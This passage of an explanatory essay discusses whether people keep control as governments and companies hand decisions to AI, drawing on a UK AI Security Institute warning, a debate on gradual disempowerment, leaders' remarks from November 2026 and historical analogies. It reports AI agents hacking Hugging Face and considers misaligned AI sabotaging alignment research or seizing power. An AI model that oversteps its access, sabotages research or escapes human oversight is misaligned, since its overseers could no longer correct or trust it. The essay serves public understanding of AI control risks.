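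Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced AI, advised Burnham on the risks in a letter of 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the institute's warning that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will always do what its builders want. The institute also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute thinks AI could outpace human oversight on the current course, though it is highly uncertain.

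A ruler who relied on AI for defence would need something close to a guarantee that it would obey. The lack of one doesn't mean that current systems usually disobey, and the letter doesn't say that alignment is impossible. But failures have already happened outside the laboratory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that over the summer, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

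Davidson doubts that AI would stay partially aligned for the years that gradual disempowerment requires. Companies could use millions of AI systems to research alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned enough to try, each improvement would help produce the next, and alignment would soon be very good. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would instead be the familiar one of AI seizing power.

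This argument depends on people recognising good alignment research when an AI system produces it. Amodei says that people should be cautious about using AI for such research because "we may not be able to trust the work". If people can't tell good work from bad, the middle state could last a long time even without sabotage. Davidson allows for something like this, accepting that it may be hard to specify what people would want in very complex situations.

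Rulers also need AI that is aligned with them personally. Kulveit expects government AI to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. If American government AI served the state as a whole, officials would be left rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served only the president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee being reduced to rubber-stamping and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's stated purpose of protecting its people.

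A ruler can lose control of a decision to an institution even if its staff are loyal. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and ordered his army to march only against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, refused, saying that the railway plans for a million men could not be changed at short notice. The refusal made little difference because the report about Britain was false, but the Kaiser could not judge whether Moltke was right. The head of the army's railway section later insisted that the plans could have been changed. An honest adviser who understood railways would have given the Kaiser a real choice, as Davidson would expect, but one who shared the army's assumptions would have agreed with Moltke.

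### Does handing over decisions mean losing control?

Davidson thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that letting them keep every important decision might one day look like letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks people stay in control if the results are what they would have wanted. Borretti thinks people have lost control once they can no longer resist, however good the results are.

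The heads of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about handing control to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said early in the month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Mills reported three days later that some employees at Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that, similarly, people should drive far less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

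Mills also collected earlier remarks in which Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems would one day lead research projects and give people orders. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But Mills notes that Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

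Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Supporters of autocracy have always claimed that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, he wrote, and even if that were true, nobody should give up self-determination for them. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He distinguishes this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of automating such tasks is mixed, because automating too much could cost people their jobs or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control.

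Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions. A finance minister might first let AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then negotiate with each department. The minister never hands over the government, but ends up signing a budget that no one in the ministry could have written or can check. Nobody in the November quarrel defended government by AI, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account it could come about without anyone defending it.

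Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying every company seems to be releasing models that can automate more. He meant this as a defence, but Kulveit and colleagues would predict it, since companies are being pushed towards the same products even when their leaders disagree in public. Wang and Altman could still disagree with him about where to stop, but none of the three has yet had to choose between a stated limit and a decisive lead.

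Earlier rulers who delegated too much are a useful guide, though the British monarchy is a disputed example. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes objected to Kulveit's comparison with it because English kings gave up their powers under threat. Parliament's side executed Charles I and its successors drove out James II, which is closer to a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power.

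The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries fit Kulveit's argument better. Over about a century, they left more and more of the work of government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, until the kings did little beyond ceremony. In 751 one mayor, Pepin, obtained the pope's approval, took the crown and sent the last king to a monastery, all within months. But the mayors were ambitious and had their own armies, so the precedent also supports Davidson's view that delegation is most dangerous when the delegate wants power.

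Under Burnham's proposed compact, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This gives a practical test of whether people have kept control. A minister who could spot a bad budget and order another would pass, even if AI had drafted the whole of the first one. The Frankish kings would have failed long before 751, because they no longer had soldiers or officials of their own through whom they could intervene.

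AI companies are approaching the point where that test becomes difficult. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work that month at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human supervision, but Amodei has not said how much supervision would be enough.
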